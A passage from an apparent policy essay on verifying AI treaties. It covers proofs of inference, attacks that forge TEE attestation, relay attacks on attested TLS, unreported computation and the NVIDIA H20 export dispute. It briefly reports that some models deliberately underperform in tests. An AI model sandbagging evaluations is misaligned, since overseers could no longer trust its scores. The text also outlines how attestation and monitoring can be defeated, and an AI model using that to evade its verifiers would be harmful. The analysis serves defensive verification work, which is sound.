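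Other shortcuts also provide less assurance. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that commits to all the intermediate values of a 7-billion-parameter model in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals only those on a path through the network. zkLLM took 388 seconds for the same model. But the faster method does not check for errors outside that path, and each proof contains some of the model's weights.

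Most of these systems prove the computation of a whole-number version of the model, while AI chips normally use floating-point numbers, which they round as they go. The two versions can give different answers. In Sable, the whole-number version picked the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. A company would have to serve the whole-number version for the proof to cover the model people actually use. Song proposes proving random samples of the floating-point work instead, with an allowance for rounding. At the default setting, a provider could falsify just under half of the computation and still pass, and lowering that limit to 10% would make the proof take about 6.6 times as much work. So far Song has demonstrated the main proof only on models of up to 4 billion parameters.

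A rival state could check a zero-knowledge proof without trusting Intel, NVIDIA or Amazon, which no signed record from a TEE allows today. But, as Song points out about FlashProve-Next, the proof shows that the provider has a valid set of calculations, but not which chip performed them. It also cannot show what the provider's other chips were doing. Zero-knowledge proofs therefore suit a few important tests on declared models when neither state accepts the other's chips.

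### True records and dangerous models

Even if all four records in the invented example are true and the company has left nothing out, the hash d208 doesn't show how dangerous the model is. Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash, so a list of banned hashes would be easy to evade. A model can also become more dangerous while its hash stays the same, for example when users give it new tools or find a better way to prompt it.

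The test score is only as useful as the test. A result of three dangerous answers out of 500 covers only those 500 questions, and the model may give dangerous answers to others. Schnabl and colleagues mention that some models deliberately underperform in tests. If d208 did so, the TEE would sign an accurate record of a misleading score.

Limits on computation have a similar weakness. Baker and colleagues warn that a rule such as "trained with fewer than a certain number of operations" may not serve its aim of preventing harmful abilities. Training methods improve, so in a few years a run below the limit could produce a more dangerous model than the ones that led governments to set it. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could hold AI at a fixed level of ability indefinitely, but they think verification could give states time to understand the newest models and prepare defences before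 others can build similar ones. They recommend cautious limits and regular reviews, so the two states would also have to agree on who may change a test or a limit, and on whether a model already in service must be tested again.

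## Attacks on trusted execution environments, 2025 to 2026

Signed records of training and testing are only as reliable as the hardware that signs them. Between October 2025 and November 2026, researchers published three ways to forge attestation reports on current Intel or AMD server processors, and a fourth attack that reads secrets from AMD's confidential virtual machines.

Researchers at Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology published the TEE.fail attack in October 2025. According to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*, it requires physical access to the server and a device that costs less than $1,000 to build. The researchers extracted signing keys from Intel and AMD processors. Those keys also undermined NVIDIA's attestation, so AI work could run unprotected while the verifier received valid reports.

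The DDRop attack followed in September 2026. *DDRop* (2026), by De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, reports that an attacker needs control of the server's software and one brief visit to the machine, with parts that cost $159. The attacker can then run any software in a virtual machine and still obtain a valid Intel report that describes approved software.

The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) covered the other two in November. Mior can make an AMD processor sign a report for the wrong software. It requires control of the hypervisor and the start-up firmware (the BIOS), plus an ordinary add-in device such as a graphics card. Skyfall requires control of the hypervisor and can read some secrets, such as a disk encryption key.

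For a treaty, forged attestation reports matter more than leaks, unless the verifier puts its own secrets, such as confidential test questions, on the prover's machine.

These are laboratory results, and some are narrow. The Mior team tested only one AMD processor, though it considers two earlier generations potentially affected. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research. That is reassuring for cloud customers, but it is weak evidence that no government has used the attack, because a government would have strong reason to keep it secret.

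### What Intel and AMD promise to stop

AMD plans no mitigations for TEE.fail because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel likewise left its earlier exclusion of such attacks unchanged in *TEE.fail* (2025). The Hacker News (2025) reports that Arm took the same position on Battering RAM, an earlier physical attack. NVIDIA also acknowledged TEE.fail, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*.

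This limit is defensible for a commercial product, since a large cloud company has little to gain from tampering with hardware to attack one customer. But ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) criticizes providers for often presenting the technology as equal to running a machine on one's own premises, which would require resistance to physical attack.

ANSSI distinguishes four possible attackers: another customer on the same machine, a malicious administrator, someone with physical access, and the manufacturer or someone in its supply chain. The last group includes anyone powerful enough to coerce a supplier. Vendors' security guarantees exclude physical and supply-chain attackers. A state under inspection would be both the administrator and the physical attacker, and might be able to coerce suppliers too.

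De Meulemeester and colleagues list several ways an attacker might reach a server, including a rogue technician, tampering during delivery, and a government that compels access. A prover would not need any of these, because it could order its own staff to open the machine. It would also control the hypervisor and the BIOS from the start, so it would meet the conditions for Mior.

### Which flaws an update can fix

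Vendors' responses depend largely on whether they consider an attack within scope. AMD made an exception for a flaw that requires physical access, described in its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, and patched it as an additional defence. Intel fixed high-severity flaws in the TDX module, the firmware that manages protected machines, in February 2026 (Intel (2026)) and again in August (Intel (2026)).

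| Flaw | Vendor's response | Can an update fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | Intel and AMD call it out of scope; AMD plans no fix | No, though expensive changes to software can reduce the risk |
| DDRop | Intel and AMD had advance notice; both generally exclude physical attacks | Probably not fully, because the underlying weakness is in the hardware |
| Mior | AMD lists security firmware dated 12 August 2026, with platform firmware for server makers planned for December | Yes |
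| Skyfall | AMD lists a microcode update dated 12 August 2026, with platform firmware planned for November | Yes |
| TDX module flaws, February and August 2026 | Intel released firmware | Yes |
| AMD firmware flaw that requires physical access | AMD released firmware despite the exclusion | Yes |

A remote verifier can see from the version numbers in an attestation report whether the machine has a fix. For an earlier SEV-SNP flaw, AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* gives the minimum value that a patched processor's report should show, and a verifier can reject any report with a lower value.

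The prover still decides when to install the update. A commercial customer wants a patch as soon as possible, but a state that intends to cheat may prefer the flawed version. A treaty would therefore need a deadline after which reports from old versions no longer count. It would also have to say how to treat reports from before the fix. Mior worked on older firmware too, so the flaw existed for some time before AMD fixed it, and valid reports from that period are weaker evidence than they seemed when the verifier received them.

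### Why a stolen key is worse than a compromised machine

If a prover compromises one machine without taking its key, that machine can send false reports about itself. The prover has to keep the machine running and repeat the deception each time the verifier requests a report. The damage is limited to work that one machine could plausibly have done.

A stolen signing key removes most of these limits, because its holder can sign a response to the verifier's latest nonce on an ordinary computer. A forum post on TEE.fail, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, describes a forged Intel report with meaningless measurements that still passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. It passed because the verifier checks the signature and the certificates, which were both genuine.

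A key stolen from a main processor worth a few thousand dollars can also discredit evidence about eight GPUs worth far more, because NVIDIA's attestation depends on a confidential virtual machine to check the GPU. Someone who stole a key in June could also sign an execution record for training that supposedly took place in March. The verifier can limit this backdating by demanding each record at the time of the work, with a fresh nonce, and keeping its own copy. Copies it received before the theft would remain good evidence, if it knew when the theft happened.

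If the verifier required a different processor number in every report, the prover would need a key for every processor it wanted to lie about, so one key would not be enough to impersonate a whole data centre. That would make cheating harder, but perhaps not hard enough. According to the forum post, TEE.fail takes about 15 minutes. If that held for each processor, 10,000 of them would take 2,500 hours, or about six weeks for ten people working full time. A government could easily do this, although it would have to ensure that all ten people kept the work secret.

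DDRop and Mior make the real processor sign a false measurement with its real key. The attacker does not need to steal the key, so the verifier cannot detect the attack by looking for a stolen one.

### What revocation can and cannot repair

The usual remedy for a stolen key is revocation. The chip maker puts the key's certificate on a public list, and verifiers stop accepting signatures made with the key. A verifier that refreshed Intel's data only every 30 days, the longest interval allowed, could keep accepting a stolen key for up to a month.

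A firmware update can also replace a chip's signing key, because Intel and AMD derive the key partly from a permanent secret inside the chip and partly from the firmware version. The company then issues a certificate for the new key, and the verifier rejects the old firmware version. Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation* covers this process of restoring trust after a flaw. If a software flaw exposed the old key but not the permanent secret, the update repairs the damage from then on.

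The process works much less well against a prover who can physically tamper with the hardware. Keys can be revoked only if someone knows they were stolen, and a state that stole keys from its own processors would not report it. Even if the chip maker replaced every key, the prover could repeat a physical attack on the updated machine the next day. ANSSI concludes that remote attestation provides no guarantees once keys have been extracted.

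The chip maker could instead revoke every processor with the weakness. According to the forum post, TEE.fail affects every TDX processor since the fourth generation of Intel's Xeon line, so revoking them all would leave the verifier with almost no Intel machines to check. Revocation also cannot establish what happened before it. If a key has been unsafe for a year, that year's records may be true but prove little, and the verifier would have to rely instead on recomputation, power measurements or interviews with staff.

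A chip maker's power to revoke certificates is politically sensitive because revoking a state's certificates would make that state look non-compliant, even if it had done nothing wrong. The state may also distrust the company.

### Speed, memory and the price of new chips

Baker and colleagues regard these problems, including the number of flaws, as obstacles to verification inside AI chips generally. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's technologies for 2024. Intel reported that AMD's confidential computing firmware had 1.8 times as many vulnerabilities as its own that year. If both figures count the same flaws, Intel had about 20 and AMD about 35.

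Another obstacle is the trade-off between security and speed. The DDRop attack, for example, exploits the absence of freshness, a guarantee that the data a processor reads from memory are the latest version. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) explains that designers left out this guarantee so that protection could cover the large memory of a cloud server.

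The cost of freshness is easy to see with a tree of hashes, similar to the Merkle trees in public logs. The processor keeps only the top hash inside the chip, and any old data in memory would fail to match it. Suppose that memory is divided into blocks of 64 bytes. A terabyte then contains

2⁴⁰ / 2⁶ = 2³⁴ blocks,

or about 17 billion. If each hash covers two items, the tree has 34 levels, so changing one block could mean updating 34 hashes. With 128 megabytes, about as much as early SGX protected, there would be 21 levels, and the chip could hold a much larger share of the hashes itself. Engineers can use wider trees and other shortcuts, but AI work moves enormous amounts of data, so even a small delay for each access would be expensive.

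Features added for speed also contribute to flaws unrelated to memory encryption. *SKYFALL* describes an attack that exploits a feature AMD's processors use to find data in their internal memory faster. Intel (2026) attributes StackWarp, a different AMD flaw, to a choice AMD made for performance. Intel has an interest in making a competitor look bad, but its explanation is plausible. A company that sells processors partly on speed will keep adding such features.

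If existing chips cannot be made secure enough, states could replace them. Baker and colleagues give an illustrative figure of $120 billion for 4 million AI chips, which covers only the price of the chips, not installation or lost working time. They based the quantity on 2023, and the number of AI chips in use has grown considerably since then.

Replacing only the main processors would be much cheaper. A typical AI server has two for every eight GPUs, so 4 million GPUs would need 1 million processors, costing $10 billion at an assumed $10,000 each. This could be enough to deal with TEE.fail and DDRop, which attack the main processor's memory, but it would leave weaknesses in the GPUs, such as the H100's unencrypted memory. States would also have to wait for a suitable product, because current Intel and AMD server processors do not guarantee freshness for all their memory.

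### Guards, seals and lists of processors

The other option is to keep the existing chips and prevent anyone from tampering with them. ANSSI accepts dedicated hardware in a controlled physical environment as one arrangement against a hostile cloud provider. For a treaty, the two states would have to control that environment together. Baker and colleagues suggest building small trusted clusters that both sides can physically secure, which is far easier than securing every AI data centre in a country. A small cluster could run agreed tests or recompute samples of declared work, but it could not directly attest to the work in the other data centres.

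To cover a large data centre, inspectors could put servers in tamper-evident enclosures and watch them with cameras, much as the IAEA watches nuclear material between inspections. According to Baker and colleagues, suitable enclosures still have to be designed and manufactured. Continuous coverage would be important because an attacker needs only one short visit to carry out DDRop. Technicians open servers to replace failed parts, so an inspector would have to watch each repair or check the machine afterwards.

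Inspectors might also open a random sample of servers. If a fraction *f* of the servers contain a hidden device, the chance that a sample of *k* servers includes at least one of them is approximately

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ.

If 1% of the servers have been altered, inspecting 300 at random gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. This assumes that the inspectors can recognise the device and that the prover does not know in advance which servers they will choose. Random inspection could work reasonably well against an attack like DDRop, where the device stays in the machine. It would do little against a stolen key, because the prover can remove the equipment after the theft and still use the key.

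SecurityWeek reports that the Battering RAM researchers consider tampering possible while memory modules are being made or shipped. A camera installed after delivery would not record this. Inspectors would therefore have to examine the servers, seal them, and only then install new firmware so that each chip received a new key. Any key stolen before the servers were sealed would become useless, unless the thief had also obtained the permanent secret.

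A list of approved processors is much more useful when combined with these measures. On its own, it prevents a prover from using a key stolen from an unlisted chip, such as one bought second-hand, but not from stealing keys from the listed processors. If inspectors add a processor only after examining and sealing it, a valid report also shows that the chip was once in a known place and in good condition. The verifier still needs the seals and cameras to show that nothing has changed since then.

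Stronger memory encryption could reduce the need for guards. In response to Battering RAM, Intel pointed to a stronger memory encryption feature in some of its Xeon processors. TDX has an optional mode with cryptographic integrity, which detects when someone has altered another machine's encrypted data. In DDRop, De Meulemeester and colleagues found that this mode would stop tampering between machines with different keys, but would not stop attackers from forging the measurement of a machine they own. Protection against such forgery is what a treaty verifier mainly needs, whereas cloud customers mainly need protection against tampering from other machines.

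### Numerous but fixable flaws

Better engineering could plausibly solve much of this. Intel says it found 96% of the vulnerabilities it addressed in 2024 through its own security work. It has published the source code of the TDX module and reviewed TDX with Google, as Windows Report's *Intel TDX Gets Major Security Upgrade Following Google Collaboration* describes. Intel also uses formal verification, which proves mathematically that a design has a stated property for every possible input, whereas testing can only try some inputs. It can also show that a repair works and has not broken anything else.

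On this view, a long list of known flaws partly reflects scrutiny. Researchers publish a problem, the company fixes it, and verifiers can confirm the fix from the version number in the next attestation report. Baker and colleagues found plausible ways to address every implementation problem they identified, though many of the technologies do not exist yet.

The opposing case is that processors this complex will always have more flaws. ANSSI observes that attackers have regularly circumvented confidential computing in the ten years since it appeared, and concludes that nobody can fully trust it. Mior supports this view. While SEV-SNP is starting up, Mior corrupts the table that protects memory, as did two earlier attacks by some of the same researchers. It uses a separate flaw, which the fix for one of the earlier attacks did not remove. Three flaws in one part of the start-up process suggest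 that others may remain.

Intel noted in a 2026 report that formal verification becomes very demanding for large components and full chips, and that engineers can miss a flaw if they state the desired property badly. A proof that the TDX module follows its rules would also depend on memory behaving as specified, which a physical attacker can prevent.

Vendors' counts of flaws are a limited guide to how secure their processors are. Intel says that outside researchers found one vulnerability in its processors released since the start of 2023, compared with ten in AMD's. But according to the forum post, Intel gave TEE.fail no CVE number, the standard identifier for a published vulnerability, so the count probably leaves out an attack that can forge reports from those processors. In another comparison, reported by Tom's Hardware, Intel counted 78 AMD vulnerabilities with no fix planned. None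 of these figures measures how many flaws remain undiscovered, or how many a government has found and kept secret.

The optimistic case is stronger for software flaws than for physical ones. A verifier can tolerate a steady flow of software flaws if it learns of them quickly, requires updates and has other evidence for the periods in between. It cannot do the same with TEE.fail or DDRop, because both depend on the prover's access to the memory, and no update has removed that weakness. On today's processors, a verifier should therefore give little weight to a valid report from an unguarded building when dealing with a determined state. A report from a sealed and jointly watched server is much better evidence, though a flaw like Mior could still defeat it.

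Baker and colleagues propose making the trusted part of future AI chips smaller. It would use dedicated, open-source designs for secure boot, confidential computing and tamper resistance, which experts could examine closely before manufacturers adopted them. Inspectors would also need to scan finished chips to confirm that they match the published design, a step that Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved research problem.

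## Relayed reports and unreported computation

An attacker can forge an attestation report so that it describes software the machine is not running, but a report can also mislead a verifier when everything in it is true. The report may come from a genuine machine while the verifier is connected to a different one. Or it may accurately describe one virtual machine while other, unreported work runs on the same hardware. Better protection for the keys that sign reports would not solve either problem.

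### Checking one machine and connecting to another

Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. A connection begins with a handshake, in which the two sides agree on secret keys and the server presents a certificate that proves who runs it. The certificate does not describe the server's software, so attested TLS adds an attestation report, which the server can prepare before the handshake, send during it, or send once the connection is open.

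Work led by Muhammad Usama Sardar, a researcher at TU Dresden in Germany, found two weaknesses in these designs. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) describes a diversion attack on Intel's RA-TLS and on a draft Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standard. Both protocols send attestation evidence in place of the usual certificate, so the client learns what software the server runs but not whose server it is. According to the IETF's *RATS Security Considerations* (2026), the attacker needs the attestation key of just one machine, which can be anywhere in the world. The forgeries that TEE.fail made possible also depend on a compromised attestation key.

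The other weakness is the relay attack, in which the client checks an accurate, fresh report signed by an approved machine but then encrypts its data for a different machine. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) used ProVerif, a program that searches security protocols for attacks, to test seven ways of tying the report to the connection during the handshake. Four used a single value, such as a nonce or the server's public key, and three used combinations, but none prevented relaying.

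WhatsApp's Private Processing uses one of the combinations, a nonce from the client and the server's public key. The nonce shows that the report is new, but not that the machine at the other end of the connection signed it. In a talk also called *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, Sardar pointed out that Trail of Bits' extensive review had missed the relay problem.

The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail* explains that a relay attacker must first extract a temporary private key from the genuine machine, which may require physical access to the server or a side channel. The affected designs depend on nobody else having this key, which a report cannot prove. Getting the key might be hard for a criminal but would be easier for a state that has the server in its own building.

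### Products affected and their makers' responses

The database entry covers only Cocos AI, a system for running AI in confidential virtual machines. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) mentions the entry alongside WhatsApp and Contrast, a product of the German company Edgeless Systems, so readers could think the entry covers all three. Sardar and colleagues do consider WhatsApp and Contrast vulnerable, but they base this on their own analysis.

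| Product or specification | What happened by September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cocos AI | Advisory in March, when no patch existed; two more advisories in August |
| Project adopted by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body | Declared vulnerable on 17 July and archived on 22 July |
| IETF draft on attested TLS | Withdrawn by its authors on 23 July |
| Contrast | Advisory on 29 July; still vulnerable, according to Sardar and colleagues |
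| Privasys, a set of tools for attested connections | Advisories in September; two components moved to attestation after the handshake |
| Meta's Private Processing | Still vulnerable, according to Sardar and colleagues, whose timeline lists no advisory from Meta |

The Cocos AI flaw has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. Sardar and colleagues compare this with 5.3 for BadRAM, an attack on AMD's memory protection, and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The comparison is not very informative, since TEE.fail has no score. Sardar is also promoting a replacement design, which may bias the assessment. But the advisories from Cocos AI, Edgeless and Privasys confirm the main finding, and other participants in the IETF have reproduced it.

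### Tying a report to its connection

Long before these tests, *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018), which described RA-TLS, warned of relaying, in which a compromised computer claims properties that belong to another system. The new work shows that several later attempts to prevent this failed.

Sardar and colleagues want servers to send their reports after the handshake. By then the two sides share secret keys, so the report can include a value derived from those keys, which ties it to that connection only. Sardar's proposal of this kind was still undergoing formal analysis in April 2026. A competing IETF draft keeps the report in the handshake and adds another afterwards. Sardar and colleagues accept that the later report may prevent relaying, but argue that the earlier one then adds complexity for no benefit.

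An IETF working group called SEAT is writing the standard. Its charter, IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, requires a protocol that binds the evidence to a TLS connection, and asks researchers to analyse the design formally while the group writes it. The group was still open to every approach in November 2025, according to the minutes in IETF's *SEAT*. By July 2026, IETF's *SEAT Use Cases* (2026) called binding to the connection "paramount for all use cases" and cited the Cocos AI flaw. The same draft recommends using attestation alongside the usual proof of a server's identity. Diversion was possible because attestation had replaced that proof.

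Two other proposals appeared in September 2026. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents one of them, TLSLatch. It attests that the server's contribution to the connection's keys came from inside the protected machine, and it holds back outgoing data until the client has verified this. Existing programs and certificates can stay as they are, which would make the fix easier to adopt.

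*TEE Anchor* (2026) instead proposes proving which organisation a machine belongs to. If a trustworthy company keeps attackers away from its servers, a client that knows it has reached one of them is at much less risk from relaying or physical attacks. This reasoning fails in a treaty if the organisation is the prover, because the prover might tamper with the machines itself. The approach could work if a treaty body issued the proof, and only for servers that inspectors had examined and sealed.

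### Relayed reports in a treaty

An attestation report identifies the software a machine is running, but it does not establish where the machine is or who it is working for. Connecting to the wrong machine could expose a WhatsApp user's private messages. A treaty verifier often sends no secrets, but it still needs to know which machine each report describes. If an agreement requires 5,000 servers in a declared data centre to run approved software, a genuine report from an approved server elsewhere provides no evidence about any of the 5,000.

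In a relay attack, the signing key is safe and the measurement is correct, so the usual repairs for forgery, revoking keys and updating firmware, would not help much. The verifier needs a better protocol and a way to match each report to a physical machine. Checking a processor number in the report against an inspectors' list would do part of the matching. Location checks might do more, though they have become controversial in the dispute over Nvidia's H20 chips.

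Relaying is less of a problem for signed execution records, because the verifier can rely on the signed hashes no matter which connection delivered them. The verifier still would not know where the work took place, which matters if the agreement sets limits for particular sites.

Sardar and colleagues discuss a similar problem with AI agents. In their view, attestation can provide evidence about an agent's technical state but does not establish who is responsible for the agent or whether anyone can intervene. They recommend treating successful attestation as "one input into governance".

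### How long one per cent would take

Each report covers only a single protected machine, so the reports may leave out some computation even if a verifier knows exactly which machine signed each one. A verifier could receive accurate reports that seem to account for every chip in a data centre while some computation goes unreported. Gloria Z calls this the "gaping hole" in the plan to build treaty verification on commercial attestation.

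Gloria Z estimates how large a fraction would matter, using a limit from MIRI, whose fellowship produced the essay. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) proposes an agreement led by the United States and China. It would ban any training run above the "Strict Threshold" of 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither.

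The limit is deliberately low because, Scher and colleagues argue, nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous abilities, and setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low. Some capable models were already above it in 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. They also expect better algorithms and data to make models trained at the limit more capable each year, so states might have to lower it.

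Gloria Z imagines a data centre with 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. If 1% of the computation is unreported, it amounts to

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.01 = 10¹⁷ operations a second.

At that rate, reaching 10²⁴ operations takes 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. Gloria Z rounds this to 100 days and calls the calculation very rough. The time is inversely proportional to the unreported share, as the table shows. The last column uses a much looser limit of 10²⁶ operations for comparison.

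| Unreported share | Equivalent in chips | Time to 10²² | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 12 days | 3.2 years | 317 years |
| 0.5% | 50 | 2.3 days | 231 days | 63 years |
| 1% | 100 | 28 hours | 116 days | 32 years |
| 5% | 500 | 5.6 hours | 23 days | 6.3 years |
| 10% | 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 3.2 years |

Whether a verifier can account for enough of a data centre's computation depends largely on the limit. To be sure that unreported work stayed below 10²⁴ operations over a year, the verifier would have to account for all but about 0.3% of this data centre's computation, or all but 0.03% if it had 100,000 chips. The verifier could not realistically rule out unreported work above the monitored threshold of 10²², because a single chip would reach it in 116 days. With a limit of 10²⁶, the verifier could miss a tenth of this data centre's computation for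 three years without the missed work exceeding the limit.

This creates a difficulty for MIRI's proposal, in which Scher and colleagues consider verification practical partly because frontier AI development needs thousands of expensive chips. By Gloria Z's figures, however, 100 chips would reach the proposal's Strict Threshold in under four months. A run of this size would also be too small for Baker and colleagues' scheme to cover.

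The estimate may be too pessimistic in some ways. Chips rarely reach their maximum speed in training. If 10¹⁵ is the maximum and they achieve half of it, the rate Scher and colleagues assume for their cost estimates, the 116 days become 231. The calculation also assumes that all the unreported operations go into one training run. In an honest data centre, they would more likely come from crashed jobs, hardware tests and small errors in the declarations, and no single run would get near the limit. But newer chips are faster, which shortens the time, and a country may have many data centres.

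### Counting computation inside the chip

One proposal is to have each chip count its own work. Chips already contain performance counters, which record events such as completed instructions so that engineers can find out why a program is slow. Gloria Z also mentions purpose-built components that would measure AI work more directly.

Suppose a chip's counter shows 6.1 × 10¹⁹ operations for a day and the declared jobs should have needed 6.0 × 10¹⁹. The difference of about 1.6% is already several times the margin for the 10,000-chip data centre. The verifier could not tell from these two numbers whether the difference came from forbidden training or from a job that crashed and restarted. It would also need to know how much computation each declared job takes. Recomputing a random sample of jobs would help establish this, and would show whether the prover had overstated the computation they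 needed.

Gloria Z notes that on-chip methods could also restrict how many operations a chip is licensed to perform. The verifier would then have less need to explain every discrepancy, because the total could not exceed the allowance. But a cap on total use does not distinguish training from inference, and a data centre that serves millions of people needs a large allowance.

Memory challenges test what is stored in a chip's memory. A GPU keeps a model's weights in high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packaged with the processor. If the prover declares that a certain model is loaded there, the verifier can demand a calculation that uses its weights and set a deadline too short for the GPU to fetch them from elsewhere. Issuing the challenges at random times would force the prover to keep the declared model loaded.

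The result is useful mainly because memory is limited. If declared weights fill 70 of a GPU's 80 gigabytes, only 10 are left for anything else. But the test shows only what is in memory at the moment of the challenge, not what the processor is calculating. The deadline must also be shorter than the time needed to fetch the weights, so the device that issues the challenge probably has to be close to the GPU. Too many challenges would slow ordinary work.

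### What the accounting would reveal

Usage counters can expose secrets because the operations a chip performs sometimes depend on the data it is handling. Someone who can read detailed counts may be able to infer that data. Gloria Z cites the CounterSEVeillance attacks, which used performance counters to extract secrets from TEEs. Counters that help a treaty verifier could therefore weaken the privacy that makes people want confidential computing.

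A single total for each day would reveal far less about individual prompts than a reading every millisecond, though it could still show a rival how busy a laboratory was. An information barrier inside the chip could reveal even less by reporting only whether the count matched the declaration within an agreed margin. The two states would then have to trust the program that made the comparison, and the verifier would have less information for investigating a mismatch.

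Memory challenges raise a different privacy problem. To check an answer, the verifier has to know the correct one, which normally requires access to the weights. A protected machine that both states trust could hold a copy and check the answers, but a developer may be reluctant to put its most valuable model on another machine. A successful challenge also reveals that a particular model is on a particular chip. Gloria Z thinks researchers should assess how each technique of this kind affects privacy.

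Counter readings are also only as reliable as the key that signs them.

Gloria Z lists completeness among the problems that have no settled design, and considers it extremely difficult to bound unknown computation tightly enough, even in a data centre known to the verifier. Gloria Z sees the best hope in combining on-chip evidence with random challenges, recomputation and measurements from outside the chips, such as power meter readings and network taps. A cheating prover would then have to keep a false account consistent across all of them.

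## The dispute over Nvidia's H20 chips and who controls the hardware

Attestation reports and usage counters depend on firmware and keys that the chip maker controls. In 2025, China publicly questioned whether it could trust an American company with that control, even for ordinary commercial chips.

NVIDIA designed the H20, a GPU for the Chinese market, with less computing power than its best products to fit within US export limits. In April 2025 the US government imposed a licence requirement that effectively stopped sales, but in July it said it would grant licences. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA to explain the risk of backdoors in the H20 and to submit supporting documents. The regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips and reported statements by American AI experts that the technology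 to track NVIDIA's chips and shut them down remotely was mature.

NVIDIA denied that its chips let anyone access or control them remotely. It then published a longer statement headed "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware.", which CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports chip tracking, has since quoted. NVIDIA argued that built-in controls would help hackers. It cited the Clipper chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s that came with spare keys for the government and was later found to have serious flaws. The company did not object to optional software that the owner controls, such as a tool for finding a lost phone. Chinese authorities nevertheless urged companies to avoid the H20.

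The regulator published no evidence of a backdoor when it summoned NVIDIA, but the American proposals were real. In 2025 Reuters reported that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who once designed chips as a physicist, was planning a bill to track exported chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) recounts a Reuters report, published two weeks after the summons, that US authorities had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of AI chips. Devices hidden in a shipment are not evidence about the chips' design, but they did show that the US government was willing to track chips without telling the buyer.

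China also had an economic motive, since it wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, conclude that later American sales of the more powerful H200 do not appear to have changed that policy. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites Reuters reporting that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in November 2026 because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Several big internet companies had each obtained roughly 10,000. Beijing would probably not have allowed even that many if it were convinced that the chips contained a kill switch, so security is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A treaty would still have to address the security argument, because either side could use it to refuse monitoring.

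### The Chip Security Act and NVIDIA's offers

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Foster is a cosponsor of the House version. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill does not require kill switches and leaves throttling, or deliberately slowing a chip, for later study. It would require exporters to report credible evidence that someone had diverted or tampered with a chip.

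The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. The bill would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require that exported AI chips have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted them, according to the text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). The department could choose among several mechanisms, including periodic on-site audits, company statements and location signals from the chip. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, points out that "periodic" audits need not be random, so a smuggler might have time to borrow chips to replace the missing ones.

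The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. NVIDIA apparently disagreed in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays Foster's account that the company's representatives responded "yeah, of course we can do this", though they put nothing in writing.

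By 5 December 2026 the Chip Security Act had not become law, but Congress seemed close to acting. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had agreed on 3 December to attach three export-control bills to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. McGuire (2026) expects in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that three such measures will pass by the end of the year, and names two of them, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act. The Chip Security Act may well be the third, since it was one of three chip bills under consideration in November.

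NVIDIA has meanwhile moved towards tracking its chips. It first offered voluntary software that, according to Parameter, estimates a chip's position from network data and gives outsiders no way to intervene. The company went further on 1 December 2026, when its chief executive was about to testify to Congress about smuggling. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that NVIDIA will require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software. The software confirms which NVIDIA products a company has and where they are, so that the Commerce Department can audit them.

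These offers do not contradict what NVIDIA told China in 2025, because a chip without a tracking feature can gain one later through software. For the same reason, the denial could not settle the matter, since a buyer who believes it still has to worry about future updates.

### What location checks can establish

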